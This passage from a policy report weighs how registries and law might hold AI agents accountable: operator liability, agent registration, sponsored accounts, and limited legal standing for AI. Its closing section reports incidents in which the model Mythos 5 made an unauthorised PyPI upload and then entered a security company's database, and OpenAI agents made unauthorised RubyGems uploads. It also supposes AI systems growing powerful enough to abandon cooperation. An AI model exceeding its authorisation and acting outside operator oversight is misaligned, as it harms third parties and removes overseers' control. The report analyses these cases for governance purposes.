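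A registry could avoid the question by giving all of an operator's agents one shared record. Suppose 20 agents share a record in Friedman and Resnick's model. If one agent defects, it gains 1 point, but all 20 owe dues again, so dues one-twentieth as large would be enough to deter the operator. If all 20 defect together, however, they gain 20 points, and the registry needs the full dues to deter them.

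Records shared by all of an operator's agents are most useful against a single misbehaving agent. They give the operator a reason to supervise every agent, whether or not the agents care about their records. But they also penalize the operator's well-behaved agents, and they have no effect if an operator can register under several names.

### The operator as principal

The simplest legal position is that whoever runs an agent answers for it. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI causes harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, from the Institute for Family Studies, likewise favours treating AI as a tool and applying the ordinary law on liability for defective products.

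This position fits sponsored accounts well, since the sponsor is the obvious person to pursue. Its main weakness is that an operator can take reasonable care and still run an agent that causes unexpected harm. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that the victim may then struggle to show that any person or company was at fault. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system that could punish an employer for an employee's violent rampage but could never punish the employee.

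Lawmakers could remove the need to prove fault by imposing strict liability, which would make operators pay for harm even if they had been careful. That would also encourage operators to build better controls. But the victim would still have to find an operator who is within the courts' jurisdiction and can afford to pay.

### Mandatory registration of agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that agents acting independently in markets need public, lasting and traceable identification. She compares this to company registration, which lets a claimant find out where to deliver legal papers without tracking down the shareholders. If the law also required businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, the state could quickly cut the agent off from lawful business by revoking its registration.

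Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an independent registry that could begin without new laws. It would give each agent a pseudonymous identifier, like a car's licence plate. Other parties could check that the identifier exists, and the registry could trace it to a responsible person if the agent caused harm. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes limited liability as a reward for registering. Courts could still set aside that protection ("pierce the veil") and hold the owners responsible.

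Like signed requests, registration does little about criminals' agents or about agents that are online without their operators' knowledge. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary schemes also fail when agents lie, when both sides prefer secrecy, or when the victim never chose to deal with an agent. They want the law to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them.

Such a duty could be a heavy burden for a free package registry. PyPI can't reliably tell which newcomers are agents, so it might have to make everyone prove they aren't agents. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create this kind of friction for people. They suggest stricter checks for riskier activities, which could reasonably include publishing software that thousands of strangers will run. But a penalty for missing an unregistered agent would fall on a non-profit with one full-time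 safety engineer.

### Limited legal standing

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting future AI systems own property, make contracts and sue in their own right if they are at least as capable as people and can pursue long-term plans. If such a system has goals its owner dislikes, it can already expect the owner to shut it down or retrain it, so threatening further punishment would do little to deter it. Property would give the system something to lose, and trade would give it a reason to cooperate.

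They illustrate this with a conflict that would destroy 20% of all resources and that humans and AIs would be equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% of the original total, on average. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gives each more than 40%, and trade would increase the total further.

Salib and Goldstein would not grant AI systems rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Copying an AI system takes almost no effort, and a large group of cooperating copies could remove the incentive for peace. So their argument does not support letting an agent open accounts for as many copies of itself as it likes.

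An AI system could also use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer gained from cooperation. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously and suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as disclosure and limits on self-improvement. They accept the remaining risk largely because, in their model, conflict with moderately powerful AI systems is almost certain unless those systems have rights. Anyone who thinks conflict is much less likely has less reason to accept that risk.

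The strongest objection to legal standing for present-day agents is that companies could hide behind it. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* compares AI personhood to setting up a subsidiary in a foreign country. If victims had to sue an agent with no money, its operator would avoid paying damages. Hadfield notes that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to meet claims. But Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, concludes that money can restrain an agent only if the agent has a lasting identity, values money highly and faces a credible legal threat.

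Arbel, Goldstein and Salib offer a compromise called the A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, which a public registry could verify. Anyone with full use of the certificate could spend the company's money, so the AI managers would have a strong reason to share control only with agents with the same goals. Over time, this should sort agents into groups that the law can usefully punish. To a package registry, an A-corp would resemble a sponsored account with its own money.

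Lawmakers are moving in opposite directions. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to recognise companies like A-corps, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. AI Frontiers argues that AI personhood isn't justified now, but that banning it could rule out better policies later.

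### Testing the options on PyPI and RubyGems

The table gives the likely result of each of the four options if PyPI and RubyGems had allowed agents to publish only under that option and had been able to enforce the rule.

| Rule for agents | Mythos 5 on PyPI | OpenAI agents on RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only in a user's session | Prevented, unless the model got hold of a user's login | Prevented, unless the agents got hold of users' logins or keys |
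| Use a temporary credential for each task | Prevented, because nobody had authorised an upload | Probably prevented, because nobody is known to have authorised the uploads |
| Use a machine account with a named sponsor | Prevented if the sponsor had to confirm the account; otherwise perhaps shortened | The same |
| Open an account that answers to no one | No effect | No effect |

A rule for agents alone would be hard to enforce. Neither registry knew at sign-up that it was dealing with an AI agent, so such a rule would probably have changed nothing. To prevent the uploads, a registry would have had to require a confirmed sponsor for every newcomer, which would shut out many honest people who don't know anyone willing to vouch for them.

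A sponsor's contact details could still have shortened both incidents. Mythos 5 took roughly 480 more actions after publishing its package, so an early call to Anthropic might have ended the session before the model entered the security company's database. A call to OpenAI in May might have prevented the June uploads to RubyGems.

The sponsor would have to confirm the account through a channel that the agent doesn't control, because any publisher can type in a company's name.

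Agent registration would mainly have clarified the RubyGems case. If OpenAI's agents had presented identifiers, the registry could have known in May what outsiders worked out in September, but it would still have needed OpenAI's help to learn what the agents were doing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both the PyPI and Hugging Face incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event.

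Operator liability would not have stopped either agent once it was running, but Anthropic and OpenAI might have tested their network controls more carefully if they had expected to pay for damage. Both companies can pay, so victims don't need to be able to sue the agent as a separate legal person. A claim against Mythos 5 would have been worthless, since the model couldn't get the money to buy a phone number.
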